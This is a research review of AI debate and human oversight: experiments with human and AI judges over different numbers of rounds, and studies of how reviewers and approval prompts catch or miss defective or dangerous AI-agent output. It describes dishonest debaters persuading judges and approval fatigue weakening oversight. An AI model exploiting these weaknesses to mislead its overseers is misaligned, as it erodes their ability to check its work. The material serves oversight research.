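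Comparing short debates with long ones wouldn't show whether extra rounds overload judges, because the judges chose the length. Suppose half of the questions are easy, and judges are 95% accurate after one round and stop there. On the hard half, they are 60% accurate after one round, so they continue for three more and reach 75%. The results would show 95% accuracy in short debates and 75% in long ones, which would look like overload even though the extra rounds raised overall accuracy from 77.5% to 85%.

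The same problem affects the comparison between debate and consultancy. Judges may have kept questioning consultants because they were still unsure, so the lower accuracy after 4.0 rounds doesn't show that a fourth round makes judges less accurate.

Judges also differed in skill. The two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, and the better half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time. That is close to the estimated ceiling of 92.5%, so more rounds could have helped these judges very little. Some may just have been lucky, since each judged a limited number of debates.

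### Three rounds between AI debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the stories from judges but fixed the length at three rounds. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. For each speech, the model wrote 16 drafts, and the researchers used the one that an AI model rated most persuasive. Each debater could write 150 words per round and a consultant 300, so a transcript had at most 900 words of argument in either condition. The main experiment collected 953 verdicts from 21 people on 47 questions.

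Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. In a separate experiment with 24 other questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Judges did much better with three rounds of debate than people did with none, but much of the 28-point difference may have come from the first round.

Khan and colleagues chose three rounds so that debaters could criticize their opponents in the second round and defend against criticism in the third. They also wanted to prevent judges from stopping too early, as some had in the earlier study. They tried up to six rounds, but only with AI judges.

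In half of the conditions, the judge could comment or ask questions between rounds. This made no difference to accuracy in debates, which is surprising because a judge can use questions to get the evidence that seems most important. It also helps explain why the debates with rebuttals by Parrish and colleagues failed. Michael and colleagues had suggested three reasons why their own debates worked better:

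- The judge could ask questions.
- The debate had no fixed end, so debaters always had to expect a reply.
- The judge couldn't look at the story.

Khan and colleagues' debates worked even though judges asked no questions and the number of rounds was fixed. Hiding the story from judges is therefore the most likely explanation, although these debates also had a third round and different debaters.

Judges' accuracy also depended on the quality of the speeches. Human judges were less accurate when the debaters were weaker AI models. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong in the main experiment, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, sometimes by repeating old ones. Another round would help only if the debater used it to present better evidence. In 26% of the debates they got wrong, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

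### What judges wanted, and longer speeches

During their trial experiments, Khan and colleagues asked the judges for feedback, and 16 of the 21 replied. None usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. More than half (56%) found longer speeches easier to judge, while 38% found no difference. Most (81%) relied mainly on quotations. Many judges therefore wanted more evidence, but people in other experiments felt better informed without becoming more accurate, so the judges' wishes are weak evidence that a fourth round would help.

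The next trial compared speeches of 80 to 110 words with speeches of 300 to 350 words, or roughly 600 and 2,000 words per debate over three rounds. It collected 578 verdicts on 32 questions. Across all the trials with GPT-4 models, accuracy in debates without questions from the judge stayed between 86% and 92%, which suggests that tripling the length had at most a modest effect. A plateau at that level would not be surprising, since accuracy was already close to what people can achieve with access to the whole story.

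Adding judges seems to have improved accuracy more than adding text did. When the researchers combined up to six people's verdicts on a question and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. This may not be an efficient use of people's time, because six judges who each read 900 words read 5,400 words in total, about the length of the story itself.

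### Claims that people already have opinions about

Judges start with no opinion when the questions are about an unfamiliar story. People who check AI answers on public health or technology often already have an opinion, and they may need more evidence to change it if it is strong.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate and consultancy on true and false claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. They selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with skeptical ones. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o served as the debaters or the consultant. Each session had three rounds and lasted about 11 minutes. Judges could ask questions between rounds, and they gave a verdict before and after the session. There were 448 debate sessions and 448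 consultancy sessions.

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate was significantly better than consultancy overall and for judges with mainstream views, but not for skeptical judges (p = 0.2). When consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges who had started with the right one kept it in only 49.3% of sessions. Both conditions had three rounds, so debate's advantage probably came from letting judges hear the other side, not from a longer discussion.

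Judges' confidence was also more accurate after debates than after consultancies. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A judge with no information who always said 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges' score after consultancies.

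Three rounds of debate corrected confident judges less often than unsure ones. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, 61.5% switched to the right one if their initial confidence was low, 50.0% if it was moderate and 33.3% if it was strong. This fits the earlier model of an evaluator with a strong leaning. The 61.5% appears to come from only 13 sessions, though, and the experiment didn't test whether more rounds would have persuaded the confident judges.

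Carro and colleagues used less familiar topics, including quantum computers, bioprinting and supersonic aircraft. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. The debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. Some of the 507 participants judged a debate or consultancy alone, and others also discussed the question with people or AI models afterward. Each person judged only one question, so nobody could learn from earlier debates.

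Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.25% to 48.75% with consultancy. These percentages imply about 92 judges of debates and 80 of consultancies. The debate judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, which makes their improvement less impressive. If the debate had only made them forget their first impressions and guess, their accuracy would have risen by almost 9 points. Their final 57.6% isn't significantly above 50%, and the 9-point lead over consultancy at the end could also be due to chance. Judges with low initial confidence improved slightly more than confident ones, but not significantly so.

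Discussion after the debate didn't improve judges' accuracy. In one condition, groups of two to four judges talked for three to ten minutes with a coordinator after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. The judges had all read debates on the same question, so they may have had little new to tell each other.

### The number of rounds

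A reader who lined up these experiments by length might conclude that debate has a threshold between two and three rounds.

| Experiment | Rounds | Other material | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 1 | Whole story for 90 seconds, quotations | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 2 | Whole story for 5 minutes per verdict, quotations | 74.8% | 72.2% |
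| Michael and colleagues | 2.7 on average | None | about 50% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 3 | None | 60% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 3 | None | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 3 | None | 41.3% | 57.6% |

(The first row covers questions whose wrong answer tempted both kinds of reader, and the second covers judges paid to abstain below 60%. The 50% is what judges would get by guessing, since they almost always started close to 50% confidence.)

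But the two shortest debates were also the only ones in which judges could consult the story, so access to the story, rather than the number of rounds, might explain why one round helped less than three. The experiments also differ in their debaters, questions and judges.

None of the studies reviewed here randomly assigned human judges to different numbers of rounds, so they can't show whether accuracy rises steadily with each round, levels off after the first, jumps once both sides have replied, or falls when the transcript becomes too long. The two verdicts in Parrish and colleagues' second experiment are some evidence for an early plateau, but only for judges who have another way to find the answer. Someone designing a review process can reasonably expect a three-round debate to be better than a single adviser who may be wrong, but has no comparable evidence that three rounds are better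 than one or worse than five.

A good experiment would hide from the debaters which round will be the last. A debater who knows that nobody will answer the final speech can lie in it more safely, so a one-round debate may contain different arguments from the first round of a longer one. Researchers could avoid this by collecting long debates and showing each new judge a random number of rounds, starting from the first. Each judge would give only one verdict per question, so they couldn't stick to an earlier answer.

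To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 84% to 89% between two lengths, such an experiment would need about 730 independent verdicts at each length. Michael and colleagues collected 154 human debates in about seven months. Having several judges read each transcript would make the experiment more practical, but verdicts on the same debate aren't fully independent, so it would need somewhat more verdicts in total.

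## Experiments with AI judges of debates

Researchers can collect thousands of verdicts from AI judges cheaply, so they can test different debate lengths much more easily than with people. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a Google DeepMind study, covered nine sets of questions and involved about five million calls to AI models. An AI judge also doesn't remember earlier verdicts, so researchers can show it the same debate after one round and again after six without the first verdict influencing the second. But AI judges don't always make the same mistakes as people.

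### Four pixels or six

In 2018, Irving and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind with images instead of text. Two AI debaters saw a handwritten digit that the AI judge couldn't see. One debater named the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest debater could pick pixels that made a 4 look like a 9. After seeing four or six of the image's 784 pixels, the judge chose between the two digits.

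| Pixels revealed | Accuracy with random pixels | Accuracy with debate, lie fixed in advance | Accuracy with debate, lie can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

(With random pixels, the judge picked from all ten digits. In the last column, the dishonest debater didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge picked any wrong one.)

When the dishonest debater had committed to a lie, four pixels from the debate helped the judge much more than six random ones. Two extra pixels from the debate then raised the judge's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, compared with 15 when the dishonest debater could change its story, presumably because four pixels were often enough to expose a fixed lie.

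Irving and colleagues tested only two amounts of evidence, which is too few to show the shape of the curve relating evidence to judge accuracy, and they trained a separate judge for each amount. They compared debate only with random pixels. A single honest helper who chose all the pixels might have done just as well, so the experiment doesn't show how much the opponent contributed.

### One round or several

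Khan and colleagues tested AI judges with up to six rounds of debate on 400 questions about stories the judges could not read. The judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. The accuracy of GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest judge, stayed about the same as the debates went on, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same transcripts, became significantly less accurate after the second round.

Khan and colleagues suggest that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive in later rounds. But in their own data, GPT-4-Turbo rated the wrong debater's drafts as less persuasive in later rounds. Another possibility is that the weaker judge had trouble keeping track of a longer transcript.

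In consultancies, by contrast, AI judges became more accurate with more rounds. They became less likely to believe consultants, whether honest or dishonest, perhaps because asking questions made them less deferential. The judges may have improved more by becoming suspicious of everyone than by getting better at telling honest consultants from dishonest ones. An AI judge that starts by believing almost every consultant can become more accurate just by being more suspicious.

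Accuracy also depended on the kind of text the judge saw. GPT-4-Turbo judged debates most accurately when it saw only quotations from the story, less accurately when it also saw the debaters' arguments, and least accurately when it saw arguments without quotations. A debater with the wrong answer can explain away a quotation that counts against it, so adding arguments can mislead the judge even if it reads all of the text.

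*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* compared one round with three in both debate and consultancy, on subjects that included reading, mathematics, logic and science. The number of rounds had no significant effect on judges' accuracy in either format.

*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed figures. An AI judge decided whether a chatbot had given a harmful reply to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. Before the judge decided, a critic argued that the reply was unsafe and a defender answered. All three roles used the same small model, Qwen3-14B. The researchers compared the verdicts with human labels, using a collection of 11,100 replies.

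The experiments used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between the AI judge and the human labels. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect. If the two agree on 90% of replies when chance would produce 60% agreement, kappa is (90 − 60)/(100 − 60), or 0.75.

| Maximum rounds | Agreement (kappa) | Change | Cost per 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | – | $1.24 |
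| 1 | 0.696 | +0.125 | $2.87 |
| 2 | 0.714 | +0.019 | $3.60 |
| 3 | 0.733 | +0.019 | $4.13 |
| 4 | 0.726 | −0.007 | $4.36 |
| 5 | 0.722 | −0.004 | $4.66 |

The first round produced 77% of the total improvement. Lin and colleagues think debates of four or five rounds add noise and let errors accumulate. But the decline after the third round is only 0.011. They also report no margin of error and varied the number of rounds for only one model, so the decline is weak evidence of overload.

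The debate rules may also have caused part of the plateau. A debate could end early if the critic and the defender agreed or began repeating themselves. Allowing a fifth round added only $0.30 to the cost, compared with $1.63 for the first, even though the models would have had a longer transcript to read. Most debates had therefore probably ended before the fifth round, so it could have changed only a small share of the verdicts.

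None of these experiments showed a threshold at which accuracy jumped after staying flat for several rounds. If debate helped an AI judge at all, much of the improvement usually came within the first one or two rounds.

### A single critique

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied debates in which an AI model, the proposer, solves a problem. A critic, another copy of the same model, decides whether it agrees and explains why. Both then give further speeches, and a weaker AI judge decides whether the solution is right. The study tested whether judges need those further speeches.

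In the comparison condition, the proposer always defends its own solution, without a critic. This comparison is fairer than those in most earlier experiments, where consultants had to defend a wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy easy to beat.

The judges could see the whole problem and the whole solution, so the critic could only help them use what was already visible. In debates about a story, by contrast, debaters reveal evidence hidden from the judge. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one.

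Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. F1 combines recall and precision into a single score, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. If 70% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts every solution has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 41%.

The table shows how many points debate added compared with the proposer's defense alone. The last three columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself, according to a review of transcripts in which its verdict was correct.

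| Debater and judge | Problems | Judge's solo success | Gain from debate | Checked, no critic | Checked, debate | Checked, debate without rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
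| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% | 25% |

Debate helped the first three pairs and made no significant difference to the other two. In the pairs that benefited, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. The size of the gain depended partly on the judge's instructions. When Elasky and colleagues gave the first pair's judge a simpler prompt, its performance without a critic improved, and the gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

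One good objection helped judges more than additional text did. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the pairs that benefited, judges reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming tasks, adding a second independent consultant didn't help as much as adding a critic.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same experiments, describes a task that shows how this can work. A program has to construct a tree, a branching structure that starts from a single node called the root. Each node's subtree consists of that node and everything below it. The program receives the number of nodes, n, and a total, s, and has to make the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s or report that this is impossible.

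In a tree with n nodes, the root's subtree contains all n, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one. The subtree sizes therefore add up to at least 2n − 1, the total when every other node is attached directly to the root. But the proposer's program rejected a total s as too small only if s was less than n. Given three nodes and a total of 3, it would try to build a tree, although the total must be at least 5.

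Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and one trivial case, found no problem and accepted the program. The critic gave the correct minimum and an input on which the program would fail. The judge recalculated the minimum, traced the program with three nodes and a total of 3, and rejected it. The judge didn't have to solve the whole problem, and a rebuttal from the proposer could hardly have changed the arithmetic.

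A judge can reject a correct critique even after appearing to check it. In another programming task, the proposer's code worked for every whole number from 1 upward but failed for 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of checks that included 0, but the table relied on a special case that didn't exist in the code. The judge then confidently rejected the critic's objection.

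### Is there a threshold in the judge's skill?

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that debate might work only with judges above some threshold of ability, and asked whether people are above it. Elasky and colleagues claim in their post to have found such a threshold among AI judges, with debate helping those above it. They are more cautious in their paper, where they report that a judge's general ability doesn't predict whether debate will help. They say that for debate to help, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says.

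Five pairs are too few to show whether judges must be above some threshold of ability to benefit from debate. On the programming tasks, only the best of the three judges benefited, but there would be a one-in-three chance of that result if debate helped one of them at random. On the puzzles, both judges benefited, so those results don't show a level of ability below which debate fails to help. The judges' low solo success rates on the puzzles can't be compared with those on the programming tasks, because the puzzles are much harder.

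The two conditions in the paper separate the pairs perfectly. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was either no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones or better by less than a point. But a characteristic unrelated to whether debate helps would still have a one-in-ten chance of ranking the three successful pairs above the other two. Elasky and colleagues considered at least four characteristics. If four were irrelevant and independent of one another, there would be a 34% chance that at least one would separate the pairs perfectly. Elasky and colleagues describe their explanation as a hypothesis.

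It is especially unclear how much checking affects an AI judge's performance. With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, the checking rate fell from 82% without a critic to 31% in debates, yet the judge's score barely changed. Rebuttals roughly doubled the checking rate in both unsuccessful pairs, also without improving the score. Perhaps these judges' checks weren't good enough to affect their scores. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, asking AI judges to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict either made no significant difference or lowered their accuracy.

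The experiment by Lin and colleagues also fits poorly with the idea that the critic has to be better than the judge. The same model was both critic and judge, and one round of debate still improved agreement with people a lot. But this isn't a direct contradiction, because the tasks were different and that debate also had a defender.

The Google DeepMind study, which tested a larger range of judges, gives some support to the idea that a judge needs a minimum level of skill to benefit from debate. Debates about an article the judges couldn't see helped the three stronger judges but not the weakest, Gemma 7B. On questions without a hidden article, Gemma 7B did worse with debate than alone. So did the strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, which was the same model as the debaters, so their arguments may have given it little new information. Of the two judges in between, GPT-3.5 was slightly more accurate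 with debate (p = 0.037), and Gemini Pro 1.0's improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.1).

Debate may therefore be most useful to judges who can follow an argument but couldn't have produced it. But every judge, including Gemma 7B, was more accurate when allowed to read the hidden article than when given a debate about it.

### Flat, rising, then flat again

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, turned the idea of a threshold in skill into a mathematical model. They measure skill by Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict how often one player will beat another. If the overseer's rating is E₁ and its opponent's is E₂, the overseer's chance of winning is:

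1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Equal ratings give a 50% chance, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

Each AI model has a general rating, g, and a separate rating for each task, such as judging debates. Below a certain general rating, g₁, the task rating stays flat because the model can't do the task at all. Between g₁ and a higher point, g₂, the task rating rises linearly with the general rating. Above g₂, it is flat again because there is nothing left to improve.

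Suppose that AI judges with general ratings up to 1,100 have the same task rating as the debaters, and that each further point of general rating adds one point to a judge's task rating until 1,300. The judge's accuracy is then 50% up to 1,100, 64% at 1,200 and 76% from 1,300 onward. This threshold is gradual, but it would be sharp if all the improvement happened between 1,190 and 1,210. The model allows for both, so a good fit wouldn't prove that judging improves suddenly as general ability rises.

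Engels and colleagues found all three parts of the curve in a simple counting game. Players take turns adding a number from 1 to 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who finishes a turn on 1, 6, 11 or 16 can force a win. Weak AI models wrote programs that played badly, stronger models wrote better ones, and models that found the winning strategy couldn't improve further.

Engels and colleagues tested AI judges on three-round debates, using 20 questions from each of four collections. Judging skill rose with general ability on three of the collections and was mostly flat on the fourth. They saw no sign of the same pattern as before, a flat stretch followed by a rise. The judges may all have been above the lower threshold, or debate may not have one. The measure of general ability was ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the chatbot reply they prefer. A model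 can win votes because its replies are pleasant to read, which may have little to do with how well it judges arguments.

Their model describes skill but doesn't include the number of rounds, so it can't predict how much evidence a judge needs. To connect skill with the number of rounds, researchers would have to give judges of many abilities the same debates at several lengths. The contrast between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo in the debates run by Khan and colleagues suggests that the best length might increase with the judge's skill, but this compares very few judges.

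### From AI judges to people

The early plateau is probably relevant to people if the debates themselves cause it. When AI debaters run out of good points or repeat their quotations, a human judge learns nothing new from another round either. GPT-4 often repeated itself in the debates that Michael and colleagues ran with human judges. For the same reason, the plateau might disappear with better debaters. Elasky and colleagues tested models without specific debate training, and they point out that training might teach debaters to use later rounds better.

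The effects of debate length on the judge are harder to transfer from AI to people. An AI judge processes the whole transcript, while people can tire or skip arguments, so their accuracy might start to fall at shorter lengths. But people were more accurate than GPT-4-Turbo at judging the debates in Khan and colleagues' study (88% against 76%), and more skilled judges may benefit more from rebuttals. Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected people's judgments but not those of weaker AI models, so a failure with AI judges doesn't show that people would fail too.

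AI judges also have biases that could distort a test of debate length. Khan and colleagues found that their AI judges favored longer arguments, even when these were worse. The judges sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, and they were overconfident, whereas people judging the same debates were underconfident. Two weak debaters also received very different ratings from AI judges, although people were almost equally accurate when judging debates by either one. A debate length chosen by testing AI judges could therefore be the one that suits their particular weaknesses.

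Taking the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo raised accuracy by 4 percentage points. Using more than three didn't raise it further, probably because the model repeats many of the same errors. Combining several people's verdicts helped more, perhaps because different people have more varied weaknesses.

Two of the AI judges in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues did less of their own checking once a critic had given an opinion, and this may be the most useful result to test with people. Developers in the study by Tufano and colleagues similarly concentrated on the lines that ChatGPT had flagged. An experiment could give human reviewers no critique, one critique, or a critique with rebuttals, and record whether they try the critic's counterexample and whether their verdict is right. If reviewers accept or dismiss a critique without trying its counterexample, giving them three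 more rounds to read is unlikely to help.

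## How people review AI work in practice

People who supervise AI agents at work can usually test the output themselves, but many of their tests can't expose the error. *Looks Fine to Me*, a controlled experiment, measured how often this happens. In it, 36 programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed a set of automatic checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it was defective but passed the checks. Code had to pass the checks before the programmers could hand it in, but they were warned that the checks covered only basic functions. They could also read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

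The programmers readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). When they missed a silent defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

Most of them had made some effort to check the code.

| What happened with the silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Added generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
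| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a revealing check | 26 |
| Fixed it some other way | 2 |

In 28 of the 71 tasks, people made extra checks that could not have revealed the defect, then handed in the faulty code. One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. No number of tests without a refund, such as a test with a cancelled charge, would reveal the error. A programmer could find it by testing one charge and an equal refund, because the balance should be zero but the code would return the full charge.

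People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. This comparison is observational because participants chose how long to spend. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair.

Better checks seem to have mattered more than extra ones. After participants saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had done, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They made extra checks about as often as before (in about 91% of tasks, compared with 92%), but the share of tasks in which they recognized the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Skill probably helped too. The six beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. These groups are too small to show whether the improvement is gradual or begins at some level of skill.

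The overall 39% also depends on which defects the researchers planted, since the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. But another controlled experiment found a similar weakness. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements about how a program should behave. They judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, and they were similarly confident in both cases. Adding explanations gave no overall benefit.

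### Approving one action at a time

Coding agents can ask for permission before they run a command. Each request is short, but a developer may see hundreds in a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. They reject the agent's plans much more often, 39% of the time.

These figures are observational, and a high approval rate isn't necessarily a problem. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. Users may also reject a safe plan because they want something else.

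Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out whether people notice dangerous commands. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

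The number of decisions seems to have overloaded the testers, rather than the length of any one decision. But part of the decline could be because the testers who reached 50 requests were the ones who approved everything quickly. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it assigned the position of the dangerous command at random, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects.

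An automated classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. Testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so counting a rejection by either the classifier or a tester would have raised the figure to 89.6%. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, and it doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in this test.

Many users have stopped reviewing every action an agent takes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent act without any approvals in about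 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Some of this may be a reasonable response to an agent that has worked well, but we can't tell from usage data whether people turn off requests at the right times.

### Larger changes and longer queues

Developers usually submit code as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone else can review before it joins the main program. Larger changes tend to contain more problems. The observational study *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 accepted bug fixes written by AI agents. Some agents' fixes introduced more code quality problems than others', but the difference largely disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the size of the change.

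Reviewers also seem to pay less attention to each file in large changes. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analyzed 330,343 pull requests from 182 software projects, without separating AI-written code from other code. Each additional file lowered the odds that a given file would receive any comment by about 8.7%. If a file has a 50% chance of receiving a comment, adding ten files to the change would lower that chance to about 29%.

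Files were least likely to need a later bug fix when they were part of a change to about ten files, and more likely to need one when the change was much smaller or larger. This is weak evidence that ten files is the best amount to review, because the data are observational and small changes may differ from large ones in other ways, such as which parts of a program they affect. More than half of all files were later involved in a bug fix, so the measure probably includes many problems that no reviewer could have caught.

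Controlled experiments have had mixed results. In *First Come First Served* (2022), reviewers of a five-file change were 64% more likely to find a bug when it was in the first file than in the last, although the amount of code was the same. But in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), splitting a change into smaller, self-contained parts didn't significantly affect how many defects reviewers found.

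The evidence on size is even less settled for AI-written changes. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that the changes projects didn't accept tended to be larger. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that studies using the same collection of AI-written pull requests disagree about whether larger changes get more or less review effort, depending on which agents and projects they include. None of these studies measured how the share of defects that reviewers caught in AI-written changes varied with the size of the change.

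In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a software company that had set out to double its engineers' output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that human reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%.

At those rates, if the number of changes rose from 100 to 310 a month, those with human comments would rise from 39 to 65 and those without from 61 to 245. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This closely resembles the model of an evaluator who has time for three documents however many arrive.

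Even so, the share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. Perhaps the lost reviews would have caught few serious errors, or perhaps automated reviewers, which came to cover 84% of changes, caught those errors instead. Counting reversals also misses defects that nobody has noticed yet. The data from He and colleagues are observational and come from one company, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

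Human review is often limited for both AI-written and human-written code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, a peer-reviewed observational study, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents. In projects that had both kinds, people took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of those written by humans. These figures may miss people who read a change without leaving a comment. When people do discuss AI-written code, they may need longer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found 11.8% more rounds of discussion for AI-written code than for human-written code.

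*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* reports a survey of developers in which 47% said that they now more often review less thoroughly than they want to, and 19% said less often. Code review left 56% feeling more mentally drained than before. Developers who used AI for reviews did not find it easier to keep up, though people with the longest queues may be the most likely to try an AI reviewer. All of these results are self-reported.

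### When careful reviewers miss errors

Reviewers can still miss defects when they spend more time and attention. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Two people independently read the same 80 test conversations, using the same written definitions of a defect. One flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged nine, including eight that both flagged. They disagreed on another eight, seven of which contained a real defect that one reader had missed. If the eight they both flagged also contained real defects, one reader missed at least six of the 15 defective conversations.

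Many of the agent's errors were hard to see in a single message. For example, a customer might ask for the price of a coffee, then ask two questions about caffeine, and then say "confirm my order". To judge the agent's response, the reader has to remember what the agent offered several messages earlier. A short excerpt could leave out this evidence, but a reader of the full conversation could still overlook it. This comparison is small and observational, and the researchers generated the conversations to include many difficult cases.

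Adding reviewers may prevent a backlog only for a while. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) defines the work of review as the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs. If that total grows by an assumed 30% a year, doubling the available reviewing time delays a backlog by only 2.6 years. This result is theoretical. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. The Act's duties for such systems now start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review.

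### Proofs that software can check

Naito's argument excludes work that a machine can check, such as a formal mathematical proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a proof in Lean, a language whose software checks every step. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for n variables satisfies a list of short conditions. The hypothesis is that, for some fixed number c greater than 1, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about cⁿ steps in the worst case.

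In theory, cross-examination leaves a judge one step of an argument to check, whereas a proof checker such as Lean checks every step, so a longer proof doesn't require more checking by people. Mathematicians still have to read the statement being proved, including its definitions. For example, the exponential time hypothesis says that for some c greater than 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in cⁿ steps. A proof that some algorithm takes 1.4ⁿ steps could pass Lean without disproving the hypothesis, because c could be smaller than 1.4. The reader has to confirm that the theorem covers every c greater than 1. The reader also has to check how the theorem defines a step, because if an algorithm could do any amount of work in one step, the theorem would be true but worthless. Finally, Lean can list the assumptions that the proof relies on, and the reader must make sure that none of them still needs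 to be proved.

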